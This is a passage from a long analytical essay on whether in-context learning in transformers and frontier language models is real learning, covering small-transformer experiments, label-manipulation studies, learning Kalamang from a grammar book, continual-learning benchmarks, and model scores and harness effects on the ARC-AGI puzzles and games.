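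The network ended up with a hybrid strategy, in which it recalled the right label but could produce it only if the label appeared in the context. In-context learning and this hybrid used almost the same second layer, and the switch between them happened in the first. This similarity also helped in-context learning develop. On data where only the context could help, a new network made hardly any progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when it started with the second layer of a network that had ended up with the hybrid.

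Singh and colleagues then found that in-context learning lasted when the matching character in the context was exactly the same drawing as the one in question, which made copying as reliable as recall. A larger, 12-layer transformer showed the same effect.

### Fit against complexity

Why would training produce a general method that fits the training data worse than a list of stored tasks? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They treat training as if it were a Bayesian learner choosing between the two methods, with a prior that favours the simpler one:

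$$\log \frac{P(\text{stored})}{P(\text{general})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - \log 2\,\left(K_S^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the stored-task method's error is on the training tasks than the general method's. K_S and K_G are the description lengths of the stored-task and general methods. The researchers estimated them by compressing the code and data that each method needs and taking the smallest file. The stored-task method must include the tasks, so K_S grows with each added task, while K_G stays the same. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

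Early in training, N is small and the complexity term dominates, which favours the general method. As N grows, the better fit of the stored tasks eventually outweighs the complexity term, and the general method fades. Adding tasks delays this by increasing K_S. If α were one half, for example, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the number of steps before the switch. Adding tasks also shrinks ΔL, because a large enough set of stored tasks gives nearly the same predictions as the general method.

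The researchers fitted the three constants on 11 training runs and predicted the answers of transformers in three families of tasks: drawing balls from urns, linear functions and classifying items. In the linear family, the predictions explained 97% of the variation on average. The fitted formula also predicted that the time until the general method fades would grow faster than the number of tasks, and the urn experiments confirmed this. Wider networks had a smaller penalty for complexity, so they stored more.

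This account contradicts part of what Raventós and colleagues reported. They found that above the threshold, more training only brought a network closer to ridge regression, even when they trained the small transformer for four times as long. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, however, networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards the stored tasks.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) suggests that the amount of training data determines whether a small transformer uses a general method or stores the tasks it was trained on. The paper studied artificial documents whose words come from one of a fixed number of topics, each with its own word frequencies. The general method is to count the words in the document so far, adding one to every count so that unseen words keep some probability. A network can learn this method by fitting at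 most K² numbers, where K is the size of the vocabulary, whereas storing the topics takes K numbers for each topic. With 32 words and 512 topics, the general method takes at most 1,024 numbers and storing the topics takes 16,384, so the general method needs far less training data. Small transformers switched from the general method to the stored topics at about the predicted amounts of data, without any constants fitted to the results. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the general method must fade as the data grow, unless a limit on the network's size or training prevents it.

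They also object to the term "memorising", which most of these papers use for the stored-task method. The network stores the topics and can handle new documents on any of them, which is a form of generalisation. A repertoire of tasks is much more capable than Chollet's lookup table, which stores single situations, but it still doesn't contain a method for new tasks.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports two thresholds in the number of tasks used for training. The tasks were Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Below about 94 chains, the network stored them without first learning the general method. Between 94 and about 7,000, it learned the general method and later lost it. Above about 7,000, a network of this size apparently can't store the chains reliably, so the general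 method should last indefinitely. The researchers extrapolated the upper threshold from how the time until the method faded grew with the number of chains, because no finite experiment can show that the method lasts forever.

### One mechanism or two

Gibson and colleagues traced the calculations inside their networks and found separate circuits for the two methods. The general circuit searches the sequence for earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what followed them. The stored-task circuit condenses the whole sequence into an internal summary that identifies the chain, then uses what the network has stored about that chain. When they transplanted the summary from one sequence into another, the network continued the second sequence as if it came from the first sequence's chain.

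The lower threshold depended on which of these circuits formed faster. Slowing the learning of the general circuit roughly doubled the number of chains needed for it to appear. Telling the network which chain it was seeing made storing the chains easier and raised the number tenfold. Near 94 chains, some networks developed the general circuit and others didn't, though they differed only in their random starting weights.

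*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) gives a different account for linear functions. It mainly studies kernel machines, simpler models that can't develop circuits because their internal features never change. As the amount of training data grew, these models first learned the average training task, then something close to ridge regression, and finally the individual training tasks. Mathematically, the general method was roughly the stored-task method without its finer details, so on this view a model generalises because it hasn't finished memorising the training tasks.

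If that is right, the number of tasks matters less than their statistics. Turnbull and Simon trained a simple model on just four price lists for three goods, chosen so that they averaged zero and varied equally in every direction. It handled new lists almost perfectly and had not memorised the four even after a billion examples. They also trained transformers on 256 lists each. The transformer whose lists had no more extreme values than a bell curve would produce kept the general method throughout. Ordinary random lists led to memorisation much sooner. Randomly drawn tasks come closer to the ideal statistics as their number grows, which could explain why there are thresholds in the number of tasks.

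The two accounts come from different task families and different models, and Turnbull and Simon limit their analysis to linear functions. In the network that Singh and colleagues examined, the methods were partly separate. They shared the second layer, while the first layer changed its role. So a general method need not be a separate part of the network that one could find and remove.

### What these results do to the collapse argument

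According to step 3 of the collapse argument, whatever training produces is an acquired skill. In these experiments, training produced a repertoire of stored tasks in some networks and a general method in others, and sometimes the same network had each at different times. Which one a network had depended on the number and variety of the tasks, the length of training and the size of the network, and testing on new tasks was enough to tell them apart. The origin reading is true of all these networks, but the reach reading is clearly true only of those that relied on stored tasks.

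The general methods also have limits, because each covers a single narrow family. The transformer that learned prices from receipts had an error of 0.0006 after 40 examples, but when Garg and colleagues tripled the quantities on the test receipts, the error rose to 0.58. Least squares still makes no error there, and a person who had understood the problem would not be confused by larger purchases. The network had learned an approximation that held for quantities of about the usual size. In the strict sense, then, it had a skill, which was learning linear functions of 20 moderately sized numbers, even though the family contains infinitely many tasks.

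Networks sometimes generalise beyond the kinds of tasks they were trained on. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that diverse training tasks can let a network generalise to regions that had zero probability in training, and its experiments with GPT-2 models are consistent with this. That goes beyond Baxter's guarantees, which cover only new tasks from the same environment. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer only on functions computed by small neural networks, and it could also learn linear functions. However, its error was still 0.05 after 50 examples, while least squares needs only 20 to reach zero.

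Some of the limits may come from missing knowledge rather than the learning method. Kirsch and colleagues repeated their experiment after passing all images through a network already trained to recognise photographs. The transformer was still trained only on digits, but with about 100 examples it correctly labelled 45% of the photographs of animals and vehicles, up from 19%.

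## Large language models that learn from their prompt

In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, on a very large collection of text. The training included no exercises designed to teach it to learn new tasks, but it got better at many tasks when its prompt contained a few worked examples. Larger versions gained more from the examples than smaller ones.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of common words, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked GPT-3 for the original word. With only an instruction, GPT-3 got 8% right. One worked example raised that to 45%, and 100 examples raised it to 67%. On words spelled backwards, it stayed below 1% even with 100 examples.

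Brown and colleagues called the whole process meta-learning, with in-context learning as its inner loop. They didn't know whether the inner loop learns a task "from scratch" or recognises one the model had already learned in training, and they expected the answer to vary from task to task. Unscrambling words was probably new to GPT-3, because the model could hardly do it without examples and such puzzles are rare in ordinary text. Its ability to translate had to come from pretraining. They added that it isn't clear what people learn from scratch either.

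If the examples in a prompt only select a task that the model already knows, the model learns quickly by retrieving that task, and the reach reading is true of it. Researchers can list the tasks that a small transformer was trained on but not the tasks in GPT-3's training text, so they altered the examples in the prompt instead.

### Recognising a task or learning it

Suppose a prompt contains film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabeled one. A model that saw thousands of such ratings in training needs the examples only as a reminder of the format and the possible answers, while a model that is learning the task needs them to work out which answer goes with which review. Three changes to the labels distinguish these cases.

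| Change to the examples | A model that only recognises the task | A model that learns from the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Answers as well as before | Falls to guessing |
| Arbitrary symbols, used consistently | Has to guess | Improves with more examples |
| Reversed labels | Keeps the usual labels | Gives the reversed labels |

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels on the prompt's examples with random ones. Accuracy usually fell by only a few percentage points across 12 models, including GPT-3, so the examples had mostly drawn on abilities the models already had.

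Later work weakened that conclusion. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), Jannik Kossen, Yarin Gal and Tom Rainforth looked at the probability a model gave to each answer as well as its final choice. The probabilities almost always depended on the labels in the prompt. Models also learned from examples in the prompt to tell which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, a task that could not have been in any training text.

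Jane Pan and colleagues measured recognition and learning separately in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), using three families of models. They measured recognition by using random labels, and learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols and leaving out the instructions. Even small models could recognise tasks, and neither greater size nor more examples improved this much. Only larger models could learn what the symbols meant, and they improved with more examples.

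In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), Ziqian Lin and Kangwook Lee then showed how a single learner could do both. They analysed an ideal Bayesian learner of linear functions whose prior has several clusters of familiar tasks. The first few examples mostly select a cluster, and later examples move the learner's estimate towards the true task, even if that task lies far from every cluster. If the first examples point to the wrong cluster, the error rises before it falls, as researchers had already seen in real models. This learner resembles the cautious one with 1,024 rules, which learned its favoured rules quickly and the others more slowly.

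Other researchers think recognition explains more. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, reached much the same conclusion as Xie and colleagues. They proved that if the pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can efficiently pick up any of them from examples, mainly by identifying which one it faces. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained a GPT-2 model on mathematical functions and tested it on functions it had never met. It tended to answer with whichever training function best fitted the examples. This result may not apply to large language models, because small transformers do this when they have trained on too few tasks, and a large language model's training text is far more varied.

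Reversed labels are the harshest of the three tests, because the examples contradict what the model has already learned. Jerry Wei and colleagues used them in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), labelling praise "negative". Small models kept to the usual meanings, while large ones tended to follow the examples. Extra training in following instructions made models rely more on the usual meanings.

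Kossen and colleagues found that even many examples did not fully overcome the preferences a model had from pretraining. The ability also has a drawback, as Zhenmei Shi and colleagues (2024) found that larger models are more easily distracted when some labels in the prompt are wrong. Still, recognition can't explain why a model would label praise "negative", so large models do learn at least a little from the pairs.

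### A language from one grammar book

Patel's example of Gemini learning a language was meant to show something larger than labelling reviews. The language was Kalamang, which is spoken in West Papua, Indonesia, and hardly appears on the internet. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues made it into a test in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), which provides a grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and a few hundred sentences with translations.

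They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters it shared with a reference translation. The best model of the time scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 in the other direction. One of the researchers, who had learned from the same material, scored 51.6 and 57.0. The models they tested could read only parts of the book at once. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, with the whole book in its context, translated into Kalamang about as well as the researcher had.

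In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Seth Aycock and colleagues then asked which parts of the book had helped. They separated the explanations of grammar from the example sentences, and almost all of the improvement came from the sentences. A small translation model trained on the same sentences and their translations did about as well as a language model given the book. The explanations were more useful for other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical.

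So the models learned Kalamang words and phrases that were new to them, but there is little sign that they learned the grammar from its rules and applied it. Chollet supposed that Gemini reused a template for translation that it already had. That seems roughly right, although the person who studied the book also knew how to translate before opening it.

### Tests on unfamiliar material

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o, on nine tasks built from strings of arbitrary symbols to keep prior knowledge out as far as possible. One task was to decide whether a string contained an even number of zeros, and another was to decide whether a list of moves led through a maze to the exit. Each model made 1.89 million predictions, with between 0 and 100 examples in the prompt.

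Accuracy was highest with 50 to 100 examples, many more than "few-shot" suggests. It also varied greatly between tasks. With the best type of prompt, the models averaged 94% at spotting a fixed pattern in a string, which was nearly perfect because de Wynter had deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data. On the maze they averaged 63%, where guessing would get about half right. Both tasks belong to the same simple class in the theory of computation, so a learner with one general method for that class should have done about equally well on both.

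The models did use the examples. When de Wynter replaced the task description with random words, the models did badly at first, but with more examples they did almost as well as with the real description. However, accuracy fell when the test strings came from a different distribution than the examples, and it fell most for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but not a robust kind. De Wynter's strict definition requires a learner to keep its error low on inputs that differ statistically from the ones it learned from. Garg and colleagues' transformer would fail this test too, because it did worse on larger purchases. Most of the ordinary algorithms that de Wynter ran for comparison, such as decision trees, would also fail, because they got worse on the shifted data. These algorithms beat the average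 language model result on half of the tasks, but they had 2,000 examples to learn from. De Wynter didn't test reasoning models, and expects them to do better but to remain brittle.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models learn from documents instead of examples. Experts wrote 500 texts containing information that models could not have known, such as a programming language the experts had invented, or the laws and past court cases of a fictional country. Some texts altered real facts, so that a model relying on memory would make mistakes. The experts set 1,899 tasks on these texts. Without the texts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

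The scoring makes these results look worse than they are. Tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements, and a model fails a task if it misses any of them. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only a quarter of the tasks. Some requirements concern the format of the answer, and about 35% of GPT-5.1's failures included a format error. But more than half of its failures involved ignoring something in the text, and about 60% involved misapplying it. The models did worst when they had to discover a law from data or work within a simulated environment, solving only about 11% of those tasks.

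All ten models are about a year old or more, and newer ones may do better. But better ways of presenting the text don't seem to help much. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) found that twelve such methods gave only limited gains on CL-bench over putting the whole text in the prompt. It also traced 95.5% of about 17,500 specification items to the task or its text, most of them to explicit statements, so the models had trouble using information that was there to read.

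Dou and colleagues distinguish the new knowledge in their texts from the reasoning ability the model already has and uses to apply it. This corresponds closely to Chollet's split between knowledge priors and meta-learning priors. Because a model can't already know the answers on this test, its score reflects a learning ability that came from training and works, unreliably, on laws and languages that did not exist during training.

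### Can a frozen model learn?

In his 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet denied that ordinary language models learn from their prompts. He said a frozen model is "not actually learning anything on the fly". In his view, it retrieves and applies programs it stored in training, and its state doesn't adapt to the task.

A model with frozen weights can still adapt through its activations, the numbers it passes from layer to layer, which change with every token. When Garg and colleagues' transformer predicted totals from a price list it had never seen, it must have held some information about the prices in its activations, because its weights were fixed before it saw the list. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences produced by a hidden process. From the activations, they could read off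 the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian observer would assign to each of the process's hidden states after every token.

Chollet made a better argument later in the same interview. He described language models and program search as two ends of one spectrum. Language models have an enormous store of programs and combine them only shallowly, while program search starts with a few basic operations and searches deeply for new combinations. On this reading, his complaint is that a model can work out only a limited amount during a task. A transformer computes each token in a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps before it has to answer.

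Reasoning models get around this limit by writing out their working before they answer. They can read what they have written, so they can try an approach and switch to another if it fails. After OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on the ARC puzzles in December 2024, Chollet wrote that it showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". He suspected that o3 searches through possible chains of thought for one that solves the problem.

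But o3's weights are frozen while it works, just as GPT-3's were. If o3 adapts to new tasks, then frozen weights don't prevent adaptation, and the remaining objection to older models is that they searched too little. That is a difference of degree, which more training and computing time can reduce.

If adaptation in a model's activations counts as learning, it's hard to say where learning begins. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) use "in-context learning" for any case where a model has learned, over many sequences, to use the earlier part of a sequence to predict the later part. A very simple case is a network that stores an item and repeats it after a delay. If it can do this with items it never saw in training, it has learned something new.

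Understanding language requires a bit more. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", a reader must connect "it" with the trophy, and replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer to the suitcase. Further along the spectrum, a model uses an invented word correctly after reading its definition, or infers a rule from examples. Lampinen and colleagues also cite work in which language models were given several related tasks in one context and learned the later ones faster, so the inner learner was itself learning to learn.

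They acknowledge that such a broad definition may seem to make the word "learning" meaningless. They reply that a model that reads a truly new definition and then uses it to answer questions has clearly learned something, and that the simpler cases differ only by small steps. However, an ability at one point on the spectrum may not extend to the next. A model may work out which meaning of "bank" a writer intends without being able to learn a new task.

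Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend measuring three aspects of generalisation: what a model can learn, what kind of material it can learn from, and how flexibly it can use what it has learned. For example, a model might infer a rule about whole numbers from examples and then apply it to letters or subway stops. The experiments with altered labels mainly measured what a model can learn.

Learning with frozen weights still differs from learning by updating them, most obviously in that it lasts only while the information stays in the context. Transformers also generalise differently from information in their context than from the same information learned in training.

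### When the context ends

Whatever a model learns in its context disappears when the context ends, unless something saves it. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), Patel argued that this is the main reason language models had not replaced more office workers. People are useful largely because they build up knowledge of their job, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. A model can become quite helpful over a long session, but it starts the next one from nothing.

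Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions about what went wrong for the next student, who has never played. No instructions would be good enough to make this work. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person.

In Chollet's formula, a person's priors for each task include what they learned from earlier tasks. A model with frozen weights and no notes has the same priors on its thousandth task as on its first, so it may learn each task quickly and still fall behind a slower learner who remembers earlier ones.

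Engineers can keep earlier work in a longer context or have the model save notes. Patel doubted that notes would be enough, because a summary loses details whose importance nobody foresaw. He had seen a coding assistant undo a hard-won improvement because its summary left out the reason for the change.

Some test results support him. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* contains six sequences of tasks, 301 in all, and rewards systems that use what they learned earlier in a sequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average reward, 0.196, with in-context learning alone, compared with 0.132 when it also had a notepad. GPT-5.4 also did better with in-context learning alone (0.189) than with a notepad (0.104) or with Mem0, a separate memory program (0.148).

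Newer agents can improve between attempts, but the reason isn't always clear. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) reports two trials for each agent. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 27% in the first trial to 40% in the second, and Claude Opus 5 from 42% to 48%. Recorded costs also rose, from $221 to $506 for Sonnet 5, so some of the gain may come from extra work.

Notes become more useful when an agent tests them before relying on them. Many agents can load "skills", which are files of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of job, such as filling in a company's spreadsheet template. In *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents write these files from experience. One agent receives a practice version of a task, writes four strategies and sends four fresh agents to try them. It compares the successful attempts with the failed ones and writes the differences into a skill file,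 leaving out anything a model would probably know from pretraining. Another agent checks the file for details copied from the practice task. In a second round, four fresh agents use the file, and the first agent corrects whatever misled them.

The researchers then tested each file on a version of the task that the agents had not seen, using 83 tasks from more than 15 fields. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29.9% of attempts without a skill file, in 43.6% with files written by people, and in 56.8% with files from SkillEvolver. The trials mattered, because files that a model wrote in one go from its general knowledge raised success only to 32.0%. The second round raised the success rate from 48.2% to 56.8%.

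The comparison with people is less impressive than the averages make it look. SkillEvolver's files did better than the human-written ones on 24 tasks and worse on 21, with the rest tied. Its agents had also practised on a task closely related to each test task. Zhang and colleagues ran the full test with only one model, and each file covers a single task. They leave open how an agent would organise hundreds of such files and reuse them across tasks, which a person's memory does automatically. Still, the files outlast the context in which an agent wrote them, and other agents can load them without any change to their weights. For jobs like these, good notes can do some of the things Patel thought they couldn't.

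The instructions for running this process are themselves a skill file, which agents load like any other. Zhang and colleagues call it a "meta-skill" and also "just another skill". This is the most literal form of the collapse argument, since learning ability becomes one file among others. But the file helped in more than 15 fields, so it isn't a skill in the strict sense. It can be short because the model can already program, compare attempts and explain mistakes. Most of the learning ability is in the model, and the file gives instructions for using it.

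Patel now expects faster progress than he did in 2025. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is AI's rapid progress in mathematics. But a mathematical problem can usually be stated in full at the start, and a computer can often check the solution, so this progress is weaker evidence about jobs that depend on months of experience with particular customers and colleagues, the kind Patel had in mind in 2025.

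## Frontier models on the ARC puzzles and games, 2024 to 2026

Chollet made the first ARC puzzles to go with his definition of intelligence, and gave every puzzle its own rule so that nobody could prepare for it. A puzzle starts with usually about three pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to one more grid, with two attempts to draw the result.

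In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair is four by four with some cells blank. The second has the blanks filled in so that every row and column contains each of four colours exactly once, as in a small sudoku. A solver who notices this can complete the last grid quickly. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average on this set, which ARC Prize now calls ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

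Language models made little progress on these puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 75.7% of a set of 100 puzzles within ARC Prize's cost limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize had kept these puzzles private to detect overfitting, which here means success that depends on having seen very similar examples (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on about 300 of the 400 puzzles that Chollet published for practice, and said that they were a tiny fraction of its training data.

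*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced a second set of puzzles that has the same format but requires more reasoning. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence, or see that a shape stands for something else. People need about five minutes per puzzle, ten times as long as on the first set, and ARC Prize kept a puzzle only if at least two untrained members of the public had solved it. The top models scored below 5% when ARC Prize published its technical report. Reasoning models' success on the first set didn't carry over to longer chains of rules.

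Models closed most of this gap within a year. At the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37.6% of the puzzles, according to ARC Prize (2025). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 52.9% for $1.90 per puzzle. That is less than the $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid its human testers, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. ARC Prize's website gives an average human score of 60%, but it is unclear which puzzles that average covers. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think then reached 84.6%, and in December 2026 a competition entry that runs offline reached 91.25%.

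### Did practice puzzles buy the scores?

The Decoder wrote in November 2025 that newer methods were simply overpowering the puzzles. ARC Prize thinks, more specifically, that reasoning models were trained on enormous numbers of similar puzzles, "either incidentally or intentionally". A lab could ask a model to invent and solve new puzzles, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeat. Millions of such puzzles would cover the range of possible ones so densely that almost any test puzzle would closely resemble one from training. The model could then solve it with little or no adaptation, even though the test puzzle had stayed secret.

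ARC Prize's evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzle files store each colour as a digit, and ARC Prize's prompt didn't name the test or explain which digit stood for which colour. Yet the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, and both match ARC's colour code.

This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not that anyone had generated practice puzzles. Chollet published the original puzzles in 2019, and much of the code and discussion about them uses the same colours. A model could learn which number stands for which colour by reading some of this. Knowing that 3 means green also hardly helps a model find a rule, since most rules would work equally well with other colours. The charge is still plausible, because the puzzles have answers that a program can check, and labs train reasoning models on that kind of problem.

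If the charge is true, then by Chollet's standard the labs' scores came from data. But the small transformers trained on invented tasks learned a stock of solutions in some cases and a general method in others. Dense practice on puzzles could likewise teach a model either one, so the charge doesn't show which the labs' models learned.

The amount of work models do on a puzzle is better evidence. If practice had removed the need to adapt, a model should answer almost at once and gain little from more effort. Some puzzles fit this description. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved the sudoku-like puzzle with only 96 tokens of reasoning, although Deep Think, the version of Gemini that reasons for longer, used 138,000. But on ARC-AGI-2, software from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, at 38 times the cost, by having the model write a program for a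 puzzle, run it, check the result and fix the errors. A model that was only recalling answers would gain much less from checking and revising them.

ARC Prize also reports that, as of March 2026, models that answer without reasoning still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1. This is only weak evidence against the idea that models simply stored solutions, because the suspected practice would have taught them to reason about puzzles, not to answer them directly.

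So the models probably did adapt to each puzzle, using a method that practice may have tuned to puzzles like these. Finding out how widely the method works requires a different kind of task, which ARC Prize introduced in March 2026.

### Games scored against people

In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to explore a game as well as find its rules. On each turn, the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, written as numbers. It replies with one action, either pressing one of five keys, undoing a move or clicking a cell. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned. The designers checked that a program making a million random moves could not get past the tutorial.

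The score depends on the number of actions a player uses. For each level,

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline. ARC Prize tested ten people on every game and ranked those who completed a level by how few actions they used. The baseline is the person in the middle of that ranking, for example the third of five. ARC Prize limits the credit for beating the baseline, gives later levels more weight and stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions.

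Because of the squaring, a model that completes every level but needs twice as many actions as the baseline person scores 25%, and one that needs five times as many scores 4%. The human mark of 100% is hard to reach, because each level's ranking leaves out people who gave up on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one.

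ARC Prize published 25 games for people to try and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics. Companies' models play 55 of them online, and ARC Prize reserves the other 55 for its competition. The table shows the main scores these models have reached. ARC Prize published the March and September scores, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results ARC Prize released on 4 December.

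| Model | Date (2026) | Standard software | Software that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

In March, frontier models' methods for learning new tasks seemed to have limited reach. Gemini 3 Deep Think had solved more than four-fifths of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4% on the games. That gap is much too large to be explained by the difference between the two versions of Gemini. A method for puzzles with worked examples seemed nearly useless when the model had to find its own examples by acting.

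In July, the gap between these scores and the models' other achievements was still hard to explain. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the 7.8% "scandalous" for a model that was helping to settle open problems in mathematics. OpenAI was also puzzled, and examined the interaction between the model and the game.

### What the software hid

A game can last hundreds of moves, and a language model has no memory of earlier moves except what the harness puts in its context. ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and blamed their scores of under 1% on recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI also saw GPT-5.6 Sol spend a long time on each action and make little progress in the runs it examined, but it traced much of the confusion to the harness.

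OpenAI's models reason privately before they reply, and ARC Prize's harness deleted that reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short remarks that went with them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. A person would struggle in the same way if they forgot their thoughts after each move and had only a list of the keys they had pressed.

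OpenAI changed two settings to match the ones it uses in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, had the model summarise its record when it got too long. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness.

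The Decoder compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just scored, but the two figures don't seem comparable, because Opus 5 apparently played the harder private games. The more relevant comparison is between Sol's two runs. Both used the same weights, so the harness was suppressing Sol's learning ability in the run that received the official score of 13.3%.

Other harnesses do more than preserve memory. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one other game, but in a second game it scored 0% with or without the harness. Neither game was among the original three, so the harness did carry over to one new game. ARC Prize concluded that harnesses built for known games don't carry over to unknown ones, but it is fairer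 to conclude that the Duke harness's strategy suited some games and not others.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further with a harness called Schema. With Schema, the model first decides which patterns in the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. Then it writes a program that predicts how those properties change with each action, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and corrects it when a prediction fails. It plans its moves by running the program instead of trying them in the game.

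With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 99%. For both scores, Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, whereas the human testers played every game once. The public games are also easier, and anyone building a harness can study them. But the reruns can't explain most of the difference between 13% and 95%. Sol's weights must already have contained nearly everything it needed to learn these games.

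It is less clear whose learning efficiency the 95% measures. Zeng and colleagues supplied the idea of writing the rules as a program and testing it against the record, which would count as a prior in Chollet's formula. But Schema doesn't contain the rules of any game, so the model has to discover them, and a weaker model given the same instructions would presumably fail. Sunehag's demand that evaluators say what belongs to the system applies here, because Sol alone, Sol with its memory intact and Sol inside Schema are different learners with the same weights.

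The Decoder reports that Chollet responded to OpenAI's experiment by saying he considers settings fair if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He accepted that different companies' models might then run with different settings, as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. In April, ARC Prize had said that its official leaderboard would use no harness, because future AGI systems would not need one. By September it was listing two scores for the same model.

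### How GPT-6 Astra learns a game

The software in the middle column of the table is ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model write notes and carry them through the game. The other software, a provider adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long records, much as OpenAI had proposed. ARC Prize found a large difference between the two with GPT-6 Astra, and the size of the difference depended on how much the model reasoned before acting.

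| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning effort hardly changed the score with the adapter but raised it a great deal with the standard harness, probably because the model there had to rebuild on each turn whatever was missing from its notes. Greater effort also made the runs cheaper, since Astra finished games in fewer moves and every move requires a call to the model.

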